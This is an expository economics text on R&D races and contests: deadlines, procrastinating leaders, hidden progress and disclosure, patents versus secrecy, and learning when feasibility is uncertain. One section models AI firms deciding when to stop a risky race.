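In Reinganum's models, firms can vary their speed, and they speed up in response to a deadline, T. T is "Doomsday", or the date when the firms conclude that the innovation is infeasible and abandon it. The firms' research findings are common property in the 1981 article, while each firm keeps its findings private in the 1982 version.

Her solution is easy to check for two firms with costs of p²/2 and no discounting. The best speed is p = W − V, as before. Substituting this into the value equation, with a term added for the change in V over time, gives

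p′ = 1.5p² − Wp

where p′ is the rate at which speed changes. V is zero at the deadline, so speed must equal W there. With s years left, the solution is

p = 2W / (3 − exp(−Ws))

The table sets the prize to 1 and gives each firm's speed. The single-firm column uses the same method, and the last column shows what happens if imitation is free and earns as much as winning.

| Years left | One firm alone | Two rivals, winner takes all | Two firms, imitator earns as much as the winner |
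|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two rivals speed up much less than the lone firm as the deadline approaches. They already work fast three years before it because either could lose the prize at any moment, while a single firm without discounting has only the deadline as a reason to hurry. More rivals would raise each firm's speed at every date except the last, when remaining in the race is worth nothing regardless of the number of firms.

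The rush is sharpest when imitators earn as much as the winner. If progress were certain, each firm would prefer to let the other do the work, and Reinganum notes that no equilibrium would exist. With random breakthroughs, if one firm waits, neither may succeed by T. Both firms therefore do some work, and do more as that risk grows.

A later deadline makes firms spread out their effort. If the two winner-takes-all rivals have three years instead of one, each starts with an effort of 0.68 instead of 0.76. But the total effort each plans to make if neither succeeds rises from 0.85 to 2.26, and the chance that neither succeeds falls from 18 percent to 1 percent.

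With a positive discount rate, Reinganum's firms have a second reason to increase their effort over time. She assumes the prize has the same present value however late a firm wins it, while the present value of research costs falls with delay. Postponing work therefore lowers costs without reducing the prize's value, so effort would rise even if the deadline were infinitely far away.

### A leader who puts off starting

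Reinganum's firms work throughout, if slowly at first. A player who can only work or rest might be expected to respond to a distant deadline by resting until it is closer. A player with no rival who weighs costs and benefits consistently over time doesn't do this. If such a player works until the deadline, the surplus from working now is

λ(W − V) − c = (λW − c) exp(−λ(T − t))

This surplus is positive at every date, so the player starts at once. In the example, though, it is only 0.35 a year at the start, compared with 7 a year just before the deadline. A player who rests briefly with three years left loses very little, so even a modest tendency to procrastinate could lead the player to delay.

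In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu study a race with such a procrastinator. The leader needs one breakthrough, and the chaser needs two. There is no discounting, and each player sees the other's breakthroughs immediately. Their example is a supervisor who hires a research assistant to pressure a PhD student who has made some progress and then slowed down.

The leader is present-biased. He counts the cost of work at this moment in full but multiplies all later costs and rewards by a factor β below 1, even if they are only a moment away. The prize counts as a later reward, so he works only if

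βλ(W − V) ≥ c

With β = 0.45, the prize and cost of the example satisfy this condition only when V is at most 3.33. Chen and Liu express the limit as a share of W − c/λ, the value of a project with unlimited time:

δ = (βλW − c) / (βλW − βc)

Here δ is 0.476. Without a chaser, V is (W − c/λ)(1 − exp(−λ(T − t))) if the leader works from t until the deadline, so he starts at

T − (1/λ) ln(1/(1 − δ))

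He starts work 2.35 years into a three-year contest. If he expected to start earlier, his place in the contest would be worth more than 3.33 before then, and he would prefer to wait.

The biased leader works for at most the last eight months, and his chance of success is δ, or 48 percent. A time-consistent leader, for whom β is 1, would have a 95 percent chance. Extending the deadline doesn't help the biased leader, because he postpones his start by the same amount. It also means that smaller biases cause delay. With three years available, a leader delays if β is below about 0.90, and with six years he delays even if β is 0.99.

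### A chaser who runs out of time

When the chaser makes her first breakthrough, both players need one more. If both then work until the deadline, each has the same chance of winning, and each player's place is worth

½(1 − exp(−2λ(T − t)))(W − c/λ)

The active rival makes the leader's place less valuable, so he has less reason to wait. According to Chen and Liu, he now starts at

T − (1/2λ) ln(1/(1 − 2δ))

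or immediately if this date has passed. In the example the date is 1.48, more than ten months earlier than the date at which he would start alone. If δ is at least one half, he starts immediately whatever the date. The chaser always works once she has a breakthrough.

Before her first breakthrough, the chaser must consider whether she has time for two. Suppose it is late enough that the leader would respond to her success by working. Her last moment of work is worthwhile if λ times the value of the level race covers the cost:

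½(1 − exp(−2λ(T − t)))(λW − c) ≥ c

Let φ = c/(λW − c). Solving for t gives her stopping time:

T − (1/2λ) ln(1/(1 − 2φ))

In the example φ is 0.43, so she quits at date 2.03 if she has no breakthrough by then. With less than a year left, a first success would be too unlikely to lead to a second. Her failures so far don't affect the decision. If the whole contest lasted less than a year, she wouldn't enter.

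The leader's effort before his rival's first success doesn't affect this date. He may win and end the race, but while it remains open, she cares only about what a breakthrough would lead to. She would work longer if she expected him to keep resting after she succeeds.

Chen and Liu distinguish three cases, depending on how δ compares with φ. Below, only β varies, and the other numbers are the same as in the example.

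| β | Leader starts, if alone | Leader's earliest start after the chaser's success | Leader starts, if the chaser has no success | Chaser quits without a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.56 | 2.37 | 2.56 | 2.26 |
| 0.45 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.35 | 2.03 |
| 0.60 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.03 |
| 1 (no bias) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.03 |

With a strong bias (δ below φ), the leader would rest for a while even after a late success by the chaser, which encourages her to continue past 2.03. With a moderate bias (δ between φ and 1 − √(1 − 2φ), or 0.43 and 0.62 here), she quits before he would start alone. If neither has succeeded by then, neither works for the next four months. With a mild bias, the leader would start alone before she quits, and the threat of her success makes him start even earlier. If the organiser keeps her first breakthrough secret, the leader must choose a single starting date without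 knowing whether she has had it.

On the dates for β = 0.45, the leader wins only 27 percent of the time and the chaser wins 64 percent, although the chaser has twice as much to do. If the leader had no bias, the leader would win 75 percent of the time and the chaser 24 percent.

A present-biased player who needs two breakthroughs can both start late and stop early. With β = 0.7 and no rival, she would work on the first breakthrough only between dates 1.11 and 2.05.

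### What happens without a deadline

Without a deadline, each player faces the same problem at every moment until someone makes a breakthrough. The chaser can't run out of time, so she no longer has a reason to quit. Chen and Liu find that she works if λW is at least 2c when the leader rests, or at least 3c when he works after her first success.

The leader also no longer has starting dates. In Chen and Liu's solution, he works throughout if λW/c is above 4/β − 3, only after the chaser's first success if it is between 2/β − 1 and 4/β − 3, and never if it is below 2/β − 1. With β = 0.45, the thresholds are 5.9 and 3.4. In the example λW/c is 3.3, so he would never work.

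### A gap in the case for waiting

This last conclusion conflicts with the leader's condition for working. If he never intends to work, his place in the race is worth nothing, so he gives up nothing by winning. Working now is then worth βλW to him, or 4.5 a year, and costs only 3.

In the contest with a deadline, the same problem affects his wait after the chaser succeeds. Chen and Liu calculate his starting date by assuming at each moment that he will work from then on, whether or not he works at that moment. But in their solution he rests until 1.48, and the chaser may win in the meantime. At date 0.5, the chance that the race will still be open at 1.48 is 38 percent. His place is therefore worth 1.25, not the 3.48 it would be worth if he worked throughout. The benefit of working at date 0.5 is 0.45 × (10 − 1.25), or 3.9 a year, which exceeds the cost.

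In a consistent solution, the procrastinator works about 91 percent of the time between the chaser's success and date 1.48, and all the time after that. He then wins 47 percent of these contests instead of 27 percent. The chaser still stops at date 2.03, and he still starts at date 2.35 if she has quit. A rival's progress still gets a procrastinator working, and the effect is stronger than Chen and Liu suggest.

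The late start depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the leader can pause freely. But Chen and Liu say that a player who stops can't return. Taken literally, this would make an early start a commitment to continue, which a leader aware of his own bias would want. Even with no rival, starting at date 0 would raise the value of his place from 3.33 to 6.65. The second assumption is an extreme form of present bias, in which "now" lasts only an instant. Chen and Liu show that if the present lasts for any positive length of time on average, a player with no rival either works from the beginning or never works. A prize won now then counts in full, like the cost of winning it.

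### Starting costs and delayed prizes

Chen and Liu propose a large fixed cost of starting as another reason for delay, and compare it to the inertia of large organisations. They weigh this cost against the payoff from the first moment of work. But a player who pays once can work until the deadline, so paying later buys less working time. With a starting cost of 1 in the example, a time-consistent player with no rival expects 5.65 from starting at once and 5.05 from starting a year later. Such a cost can keep the player out but doesn't by itself justify a late start. It can delay a present-biased player, who would bear the cost today and receive the benefits later.

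A prize paid only at the deadline, like an annual bonus, is a more convincing reason for delay. An early breakthrough then doesn't bring the money any sooner, but starting later postpones the cost of the work. If the discount rate is 10 percent, a time-consistent player with no rival starts about three years before the payment date. In a five-year contest, resting for the first two years raises the value of the project from 3.31 to 3.61.

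Chen and Liu show that contestants who face rivals may also wait if the payment date is far enough away, but competition makes this much less likely. With two equal players and the same numbers, both would wait at first only if the payment date were more than about eleven and a half years away.

### When the most breakthroughs win

In many contests the prize goes to the player with the best result at the deadline, not to the first to reach a fixed goal. Lang, Seel and Strack's *Deadlines in stochastic contests* (2014) analyses a contest in which two players collect breakthroughs before the deadline, and the one with more wins. Each player decides when to stop paying for research without seeing the other's breakthroughs.

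If the deadline is short, each player works until she has a certain number of breakthroughs and then stops. Suppose the prize is 12, work costs 3 a year, breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 1 a year and a coin toss settles ties. If the rival plans to stop after one breakthrough, a player's first breakthrough raises her chance of winning by one half, because it turns a tie into a win if the rival has none and a loss into a tie if he has one. That makes it worth 6, twice its expected cost of 3.

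A second breakthrough helps a player only if her rival has one. If the rival has one with probability q, the second breakthrough is worth 6q, so the player stops after her first when q is below one half, which is the case for deadlines of up to about eight months. Lang, Seel and Strack prove that the equilibrium is unique when the deadline is short.

With a long deadline, both players would almost certainly reach any fixed target, and either could then win by making one more breakthrough. The players therefore have to be unpredictable. Lang, Seel and Strack show that their final numbers of breakthroughs can follow the distribution of bids in an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest wins. Suppose the rival in the example is equally likely to finish with zero, one, two or three breakthroughs. Each of a player's first three breakthroughs then raises her chance of winning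 by a quarter. That is worth 3, which equals the breakthrough's expected cost, so she is willing to stop at any number from zero to three. Each player spends 4.5 on average, so together they spend three-quarters of the prize.

Other equilibria are possible. *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (2023) finds a continuum of them when bids must be whole numbers and the weaker player values the prize at an even number of units. Here the prize is worth four breakthroughs. The players are also in equilibrium if each stops at either one or three with equal probability, but together they now spend the prize's full value on average.

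Lang, Seel and Strack find that expected effort can be highest at a short or intermediate deadline, so giving players more time may reduce effort. *Contests with Endogenous Deadlines* (2018) reaches a related conclusion in another model, where an organiser who can choose both the announcement date and the deadline should announce the contest immediately and set a short deadline.

Hiding the score also affects effort. *To Fight or to Give Up?* examines a contest in which two players see each other's positions in real time and whoever is ahead at the deadline wins. Effort is high while they are tied but collapses quickly once one leads. A larger prize therefore doesn't always increase total effort.

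### Letting progress decide when the contest ends

An organiser need not fix the closing date in advance. In *Breakthroughs, deadlines, and self-reported progress*, Green and Taylor consider a sponsor who pays one researcher for a project with several stages but can't see intermediate progress. The best contract guarantees funding until a certain date. A researcher who reports progress at that date gets a fairly short final deadline. Otherwise a probation period begins, in which the sponsor ends the project at random, at a constant rate, until the researcher reports progress. This constant risk of closure works like a higher discount rate, so the researcher faces no approaching deadline during probation.

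In *Optimal Feedback in Contests* (2022), Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues look for the contest that produces the most effort for a given prize. The organiser sees successes but not effort, and chooses when the contest ends, how to divide the prize and what to tell the contestants. Each contestant can succeed only once, and the chance of success per unit of time is constant while they work. There is no discounting.

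Contestants won't take part if they expect to lose money, so their combined expected costs can't exceed the prize W. An organiser can therefore expect at most W/c of total effort. A contest reaches this maximum if someone always receives the prize and the contestants break even on average. A contest with a fixed deadline falls short if the deadline can pass without a success, because the prize then goes unclaimed.

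One solution is what Ely and colleagues call a cyclical egalitarian contest. The organiser sets a provisional deadline. If anyone has succeeded by then, the contest ends and all successful contestants share the prize equally. Otherwise the organiser starts another cycle of the same length. Contestants learn of their own success immediately but learn of their rivals' success only at the end of a cycle. With a constant arrival rate, a cycle without a success leaves everyone in the same position as before, so the same cycle length works again.

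With two contestants, a prize of 5, a cost of 3 a year and an arrival rate of 1, the right cycle lasts about 19 months, which gives each contestant an 80 percent chance of success within it. A successful contestant has an 80 percent chance of having to share the prize, so success is worth 3 on average. The expected return from a short period of work therefore equals its cost at every date in the cycle.

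Hiding rivals' successes is essential, because a contestant who knew that the other had already succeeded would expect only 2.5 from a success and would quit. Without that knowledge, a contestant continues because the rival may still fail. The two contestants together work 1.67 years on average, compared with one year if the first success won the whole prize.

This result leaves contestants exactly indifferent between working and resting, so one whose costs were even slightly higher than the organiser believed would not work at all.

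The cyclical contest can also be slow, because it continues until the end of the cycle even if everyone has already succeeded. Ely and colleagues prove that, among contests with the same total effort, the fastest give contestants a second chance. Such a contest runs until a set number of contestants have succeeded and then enters a final countdown, which ends early if one more succeeds. The Netflix Prize, offered for making one of the company's prediction algorithms 10 percent more accurate, similarly had a 30-day countdown after the first entry reached the target.

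In the two-person example, the organiser could announce the first success and give the other contestant 13 more months. If both succeed, the second must receive 3, or they would have no reason to continue, and the first receives 2. If the second fails, the first receives the whole 5, so the first success is also worth 3 on average. This contest lasts 14 months on average, compared with 20 for the cyclical one.

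Ely and colleagues extend the second-chance result to contestants who can succeed more than once, who have different arrival rates, or whose arrival rate rises as they work. All these designs are for an organiser who values effort or further successes after the first. If only the first success matters, as in a patent race, giving the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed works just as well.

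## Hidden progress and the choice to reveal it

In the staged races described above, each firm usually learns immediately when its rival completes a stage. Real laboratories often keep this secret, so a firm may know only that nobody has won yet. It then has to estimate its rival's position from the time that has passed, like the outsider who couldn't see the stages of a project. Elapsed time is useful evidence here even though the arrival rate within each stage is still constant.

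### Estimating an unseen rival's position

Suppose the rival needs two breakthroughs and works at speed e₀ on the first stage and e₁ on the second. Let q be the probability that it has completed the first stage, given that the race is still open. Over a short interval dt, a rival on the first stage completes it with probability e₀ dt, which adds (1 − q)e₀ dt to q. A rival on the second stage wins with probability e₁ dt, which takes away qe₁ dt. The race stays open with probability 1 − qe₁ dt, so by Bayes' rule the new belief is

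(q + (1 − q)e₀ dt − qe₁ dt) / (1 − qe₁ dt)

Leaving out terms in dt squared, the belief changes at the rate

dq/dt = (1 − q)(e₀ − e₁q)

The firm's own failures don't enter this equation, because the two firms' luck is independent.

With constant speeds of 0.35 and 0.70, the belief is 23 percent after one year, 33 percent after two and 45 percent after five. It then levels off at e₀/e₁, which is one half. A rival working at these speeds has an 83 percent chance of completing the first stage within five years, but a rival that completed it early would probably have won by then. If the second stage is no faster than the first, the belief rises towards certainty. When both stages have the same rate λ, the belief equals the outsider's estimate, λt/(1 + λt).

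### Effort when neither firm can see the other

Kocourek applies this equation to Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race with quadratic costs. Neither firm can see the other's breakthroughs or speed. When costs are p²/2, a firm works at speed V₁ − V₀ on the first stage and W − V₁ on the second, where V₀ is the value of having no breakthrough and V₁ is the value of having one. Both values now depend on q, which each firm updates continuously. He proves that the race has only one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. The table gives the approximate equilibrium speeds for the running example, with W = 1 and r = 0.1.

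| Years since the start | Belief that the rival has completed stage one | Speed on stage one | Speed on stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Long run | 52% | 0.30 | 0.58 |

A firm without a breakthrough gradually slows down. When it makes one, its speed jumps and then keeps rising until one firm wins. The speed keeps rising because the value of the firm's position, V₁, falls as the rival becomes more likely to be one step from the prize. The first-stage slowdown is less obvious because V₀, the value of being without a breakthrough, also falls. Kocourek shows that V₁ falls faster, so the gain from reaching the second stage shrinks.

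When progress is public, the same firms change speed abruptly, between 0.25 for a follower and 0.70 for level firms near the end. Secrecy smooths out these changes because, compared with firms that know their positions, a follower works harder and two level firms near the end work less hard.

The steady rise and fall depend on both firms starting from the same point. If one firm may start with a breakthrough, the rival's belief that it has one can later fall. The rival then becomes more hopeful and reverses course, speeding up on the first stage or easing off on the second.

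Kocourek also solves the race in which everyone knows that firm A has completed the first stage, while firm B's progress is hidden. A speeds up over time because B is increasingly likely to have caught up. B knows where A stands, but its speed changes too because it knows that A is becoming more worried. If B has caught up, it works harder than A and has better prospects, since A doesn't realise that the race is level.

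### Whether to announce a breakthrough

A firm that has completed the first stage might want its rival to know. In Kocourek's model, firms can prove a success without giving away any technology, much as Samsung did by releasing a video of a working folding phone. A firm can't prove that it has had no success.

A firm that announces it has completed the first stage discourages a rival still working on that stage, but the announcement has two drawbacks. A rival that has also completed the stage, or does so later, will work harder because it knows the race is level. The announcing firm also becomes the less informed of the two, because its rival will never want to announce second. The announcing firm is already one step from the prize, and the rival's news could only make it work harder.

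A firm therefore gains from announcing if its rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. With costs of αp²/2, the choice depends on the ratio αr/W, which Kocourek calls the difficulty of the research. He finds numerically that firms never announce if the ratio is below about 0.111 and that the first to succeed announces immediately if it is above about 0.171. In the running example the ratio is 0.1, so neither firm announces. If the prize were below 0.59 instead of 1, the first firm to succeed would announce immediately.

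When the prize is between 0.59 and 0.90, each firm would like the other to announce a breakthrough first, as in a war of attrition. A firm announces a new breakthrough only with some probability, and never after a certain date.

A larger prize thus leads to more secrecy. Both firms work faster, so the rival will probably catch up soon, and an announcement would then usually make it speed up. When the prize is small and firms announce immediately, a firm that hears no announcement knows that its rival has had no success. Its belief that the rival has succeeded therefore stays at zero, and both firms work at a constant speed until the first announcement.

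Firms with different costs can make different choices about revealing progress. When the prize and the discount rate are both 1, a firm with α = 0.1 announces an early success, while its rival with α = 0.2 never does. The low-cost firm has more reason to expect that its rival is still behind.

The firms do better when they can choose whether to announce their progress than when they must announce it, and at least as well as when they cannot. If the ratio is below about 0.146, they also do better when progress must stay secret than when it must be disclosed. The differences are small, however. In the running example, the race is worth about 0.180 to each firm at the start whether progress is public or hidden.

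### A leader who cannot see the chaser

In Chen and Liu's contest, the present-biased leader needs one breakthrough and the chaser needs two. If progress is public, the leader can wait for news of the chaser's first success before he decides when to start. If it is hidden, he hears nothing unless somebody wins, so Chen and Liu have him choose a single starting date. It lies between the date he would choose if he knew she had had her first success and the date he would choose if he knew she had not. In the earlier example with β = 0.45, these dates are 1.48 and 2.35.

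To find the date, Chen and Liu set the leader's belief that the chaser has made a breakthrough at 1 − exp(−λt), the probability that a first breakthrough arrives by time t. They use this formula for as long as a chaser without a breakthrough would keep working. But the leader also knows that the chaser hasn't won, and a chaser with an early breakthrough might well have won by then. Including this gives λt/(1 + λt), a formula that also appears in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) for two stages with equal rates. After two years the first formula gives 86 percent and the second 67 percent. Chen and Liu also hold the belief constant once a chaser without a breakthrough would have quit. It should fall from then on, because the longer the chaser goes without winning, the less likely it is that she has a breakthrough.

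The error affects the leader's starting date in every case where the chaser takes part. It also affects the condition for whether he starts before or after she quits, and her quitting date if she quits before he starts. Under Chen and Liu's equations, the leader in the example starts at 1.89, before the chaser would quit at 2.03. With the corrected belief, he is less worried about her and waits until 2.10 to start, while she quits at 2.08, before he starts.

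The main result about the chaser still holds. She never quits earlier in the hidden contest than in the public one. Her decision to continue depends on how soon the leader would be working after her first success. The result requires only that he start no earlier than he would after an announcement, which is true whatever he believes.

They compare the leader's starting date in the hidden contest with his average starting date in the public one, which is 1.62 here. Their numerical work suggests that he starts earlier in the public contest unless the deadline is short. The corrected belief delays his start in the hidden contest, which strengthens this finding. But they calculated the short-deadline exceptions with the wrong belief, so some of them may disappear.

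As in the public contest, the calculation also ignores the chance that the chaser wins while the leader rests. In a consistent solution, the leader works part of the time from the beginning. In the example, the share of time he works is about 0.91 times his belief that the chaser has a breakthrough, and he works full time from date 2.10. The chaser quits at date 2.06 if she has had no success.

This weakens the case for announcing her progress. If the leader rested until his starting date, he would win 27 percent of public contests and 18 percent of hidden ones. In the consistent solutions, he wins 47 percent of public contests and 48 percent of hidden ones, so an organiser who wanted to get him working would gain almost nothing from the announcement.

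### Licences and patents for the first stage

Besides announcing that it has completed the first stage, a firm may be able to license its result to a follower, as in Grossman and Shapiro's public race. In the running example, when progress is public, a fee between 0.23 and 0.25 would benefit both firms.

If progress is hidden, a firm that would otherwise keep quiet may announce a breakthrough so that it can sell a licence. A firm that completes the first stage at the very start has a position worth 0.52 if it says nothing. If it announces the result and charges the most that a rival without a breakthrough would pay, it can expect more than 0.53. Announcing becomes less attractive over time, because the rival is more likely to have completed the stage already and would then not buy a licence.

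An interim patent that forces the rival to stop gives a firm a stronger incentive to reveal its progress. It makes the leader's position worth 0.64, so a firm would file as soon as it could.

### Why a larger prize can discourage patenting

Kim and Poggi study a firm that discovers a faster way to finish a project. Their example is vaccine makers at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, who could use established viral vectors or first work out how to use messenger RNA. Each firm divides its resources between developing the product with the old technology and searching for the new one. Every arrival rate is constant, firms don't discount the future, and the first to develop the product wins the whole prize.

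Suppose that development takes four years on average with the old technology. Finding the new technology takes two years, and development with it takes one more. Each firm spends $1 million a year throughout. Together the firms do best if both search until one succeeds, and the successful firm then shares the technology.

A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and make its rival a take-it-or-leave-it licence offer. If the rival refuses, it has to continue with the old technology, so the most it will pay is the difference between its expected payoff with the new technology and with the old.

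The firm can instead keep its discovery secret and develop the product alone. Its rival expects any discovery to be patented, so it keeps searching for a technology the firm already has. If the rival finds the technology and applies for a patent, the first firm may be able to invoke a prior-use defence, the right to continue using a technology it developed independently. The table assumes that this defence always succeeds and gives payoffs in millions of dollars from the moment of discovery.

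| | Prize of 10 | Prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer, if it patents and licenses | 7.8 | 31.8 |
| Discoverer, if it keeps the secret | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Rival, if the discoverer patents and licenses | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Rival, if the discoverer keeps the secret | 0.8 | 5.8 |

Secrecy delays the product by four months on average, which costs the two firms about 0.7 million in total, whatever the size of the prize. It also harms the rival, which would have a better chance of winning if it knew about the discovery, stopped searching and fell back on the old technology. A patent application reveals the discovery, so it gives the rival a better alternative to buying a licence and limits the fee the discoverer can charge. The rival's loss from secrecy grows with the prize, from 0.4 million when the prize is 10 million to 1.4 million when it is 40 million. With the larger prize, the discoverer gains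 more at its rival's expense than the delay costs both firms together.

With these numbers, the discoverer patents if the prize is below 19 million and prefers secrecy if it is higher. A weaker prior-use defence makes secrecy riskier, because the discoverer is more likely to lose the right to use its own discovery. If the defence succeeds no more than two-thirds of the time, the discoverer patents however large the prize is.

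These figures are for testing whether one firm would break away when it expects its rival to patent. Kim and Poggi also find an equilibrium, for a range of arrival rates, in which neither firm ever patents. This equilibrium requires a strong defence and a prize at least as large as the one that makes a single firm break away. For cases in between, they expect firms to disclose some discoveries and hide others. If prior-use rights are strong, a moderate prize may therefore lead to faster innovation than a very small or very large one.

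Firms in this model conceal the new technology only when rivals can't see that they have found it. If discoveries are visible, the first firm to find the technology always patents and licenses it. Kim and Poggi also report that in 2023 Chatterjee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about large rewards, in a model where rivals can copy a disclosed discovery.

Kocourek's firms also become more secretive as the prize grows, because they fear that a rival close behind will work harder. Kim and Poggi's discoverer instead wants its rival to keep working on the wrong thing. In both models, a larger prize increases what a firm stands to lose from a well-informed competitor.

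### When to patent an invention that is still improving

Secrecy can also give a firm time to improve its discovery. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) model a race in which each firm pays a flow cost and waits for a hidden breakthrough that arrives at a constant rate. After the breakthrough, the invention grows in value, quickly at first and then more slowly. A firm may patent at any time, which ends the race and discloses the technology to future competitors.

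In a simplified version of the firm's choice, further work costs nothing and the firm gets nothing if its rival patents first. While the firm waits, its invention grows in value, but it forgoes interest at rate r and runs a risk, at rate h, that the rival will patent first. The firm should patent when the value's proportional growth rate falls to r + h. If the value grows with the square root of the time since the breakthrough, that growth rate after s years is 1/(2s). When r is 10 percent a year, a firm with no rival waits five years. If it has a rival and h is 0.4 a year, it waits only one year, and its invention is then worth less than half what it would be after five.

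Hopenhayn and Squintani call this the fear of pre-emption, and they argue that it can make firms patent too early from society's point of view. Earlier work focused mostly on the risk that firms would disclose too late. This can also happen, because a firm that delays ignores the money its competitors are spending in the meantime. The firm may also value the option to wait more or less than society does, which can push disclosure later or earlier.

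Stronger patents also have an ambiguous effect on when firms disclose. They raise the value of holding a patent now, but they may also raise the value of holding a better one later. Firms disclose later if the second effect is larger.

In an extended version of the model, each patent starts a new race that builds on it, and some firms drop out between races. A firm that may soon drop out gains little from letting others build on its invention, so it keeps the invention secret for longer. When there are more competitors, firms fear pre-emption more and disclose sooner. Weak patents are best when either the risk of dropping out or the fear of pre-emption clearly dominates, while strong patents are best only when the two are fairly evenly balanced. Strong patents help in that case because they encourage firms to spend longer on research rather than because they speed up disclosure.

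Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted this version to summary statistics from the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. In the fitted model, the best research period for society is 43 percent longer than the one firms choose. Weakening patents until the industry could support only two of its four firms would raise welfare by 46 percent. With the number of firms unchanged, weaker patents would raise it by only 5 percent, so almost all of the gain comes from reducing competition. They couldn't observe how quickly an invention gains value, so they chose those parameters to match the industry's research times and rates of return. The result therefore illustrates how strong the fear of pre-emption might be, but doesn't measure it directly.

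### Stopping when a rival may not notice

A firm may also be unable to see whether its rival is still working. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, examine this problem in a race where the random event is a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's technology advances at a constant pace until the firm stops, after which the firm can't restart. While either firm is advancing, disaster strikes at a rate that depends on the more advanced technology. Existing technology is safe, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Competition in artificial intelligence motivates the model. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour slowing down if their rivals did too.

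Suppose that a firm earns a profit of π a year and its rival has already stopped. If the firm stops now, it keeps π for ever, which is worth π/r. Let g be the proportional rate at which further progress would raise its profit, and h the rate of disaster. Advancing for a short time dt and then stopping is worth

π dt + (1 − r dt − h dt)(1 + g dt)π/r = π/r + (g − h)(π/r) dt

where terms in dt squared are left out. The firm should stop when g is no greater than h. The discount rate drops out because the firm earns its current profit while it advances as well as after it stops.

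This test is too optimistic for a firm whose rival is still advancing, because the rival's progress will reduce the firm's profit. Even so, Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the first date at which two equally advanced firms would pass the test. At that date, a firm left to advance alone would choose to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will follow at once, and both prefer stopping together to continuing. The more advanced firm also goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

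Suppose each firm's profit rises by 20 percent a year with its own progress and falls by 15 percent a year with its rival's. If the disaster rate starts at 5 percent a year and grows at a rate of 30 percent a year, both firms stop after 4.6 years, as would a monopolist. If the disaster rate starts at 30 percent a year, both firms stop immediately.

Suppose the rival notices a stop only after a random delay, with a constant detection rate. Until then, the firm that stopped loses profit to its advancing rival and remains exposed to the disaster. The table gives the value of stopping first, in multiples of the firm's current annual profit, if the rival continues until it notices. It uses the constant disaster rate of 30 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent.

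| Average delay before the rival notices | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| 1 year | 7.1 |
| 5 years | 4.0 |
| 12.5 years | 2.9 |
| The rival never notices | 1.8 |

Racing until disaster strikes is worth 2.9 times current annual profit. If the average delay is longer than 12.5 years, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it sees a stop. Both racing until the disaster is then an equilibrium, although each would be more than three times better off if they stopped together. There are also equilibria in which the firms stop. A more dangerous technology makes it easier to stop first, because racing loses more of its value than stopping does. At a disaster rate of 60 percent a year, the critical delay rises to 27.5 years.

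With shorter delays, the firms are tempted to wait for each other. The firm that stops second has a lead for as long as its rival's stop goes unnoticed, so each would like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that this temptation is limited when detection is fast, because the lead is then brief while every further day of joint racing has a definite cost. Under some conditions on long-run profits and risks, the firms stop later than they would have with immediate observation, but the extra time shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

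Faster detection can do harm if each firm also suspects that its rival may never stop. It makes stopping first less risky, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival is reasonable. At intermediate levels of trust, two firms that would otherwise have stopped together at the start may each wait to confirm that the other has stopped, so neither stops.

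## When nobody knows whether the project can succeed

In an earlier example, a laboratory was right to continue after ten years of failure because its director was certain that the arrival rate was 0.5 a year. Suppose instead that she is only 95 percent sure the idea is sound, and that an unsound idea never produces a breakthrough. After ten years of failure, she should be 11 percent sure that it is sound, and should have closed the laboratory more than three years earlier.

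### How failure lowers the odds

Let q be the belief that the project is feasible. If it is, breakthroughs arrive at rate λ during work, and otherwise they never arrive. A feasible project goes t years without success with probability exp(−λt), while an infeasible one always does. By Bayes' rule, the odds of feasibility after t years of failed work are therefore

q/(1 − q) = (initial odds) × exp(−λt)

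The true arrival rate is still constant, but the rate the laboratory should expect, qλ, falls as it works. Rest leaves the belief unchanged.

Over a short interval dt, work costs c dt and wins the prize with probability qλ dt. It pays for itself if qλW is at least c, so the cutoff belief is

q\* = c/(λW)

Below the cutoff, the laboratory should stop for good, because another failure would only make the project look worse. Above the cutoff, it gains nothing by delaying. If the project is certainly feasible (q = 1), the rule reduces to λW > c.

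With the earlier figures of W = 10, c = 3 and λ = 1 and a starting belief of 0.8, the odds that the project is feasible start at 4. Without a breakthrough, they fall to 3/7 at the cutoff belief of 0.3, so a single worker stops after ln(4 ÷ (3/7)) = 2.23 years. The chance of success is 71 percent. If the project is feasible, the worker still has an 11 percent chance of giving up on it.

A higher arrival rate λ makes each year of work more valuable, but it also makes a year without a breakthrough stronger evidence that the project cannot succeed. The worker stops after 1.96 years with λ = 0.5 and after 1.56 years with λ = 2, both sooner than with λ = 1. The chance of success still rises with λ, from 50 percent at λ = 0.5 to 71 percent at λ = 1 and 76 percent at λ = 2.

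When two rivals work on the same idea and see each other's results, each learns from both sets of failures, so the odds fall by the factor exp(−2λt). *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) shows that if the first to succeed takes the whole prize, every contestant works at full effort until the common belief reaches c/(λW). The two rivals therefore stop after 1.12 years. Together they do the same 2.23 years of work as the single worker, with the same chance of success. More rivals would shorten the race further without changing the total amount of work.

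### Racing at a variable speed

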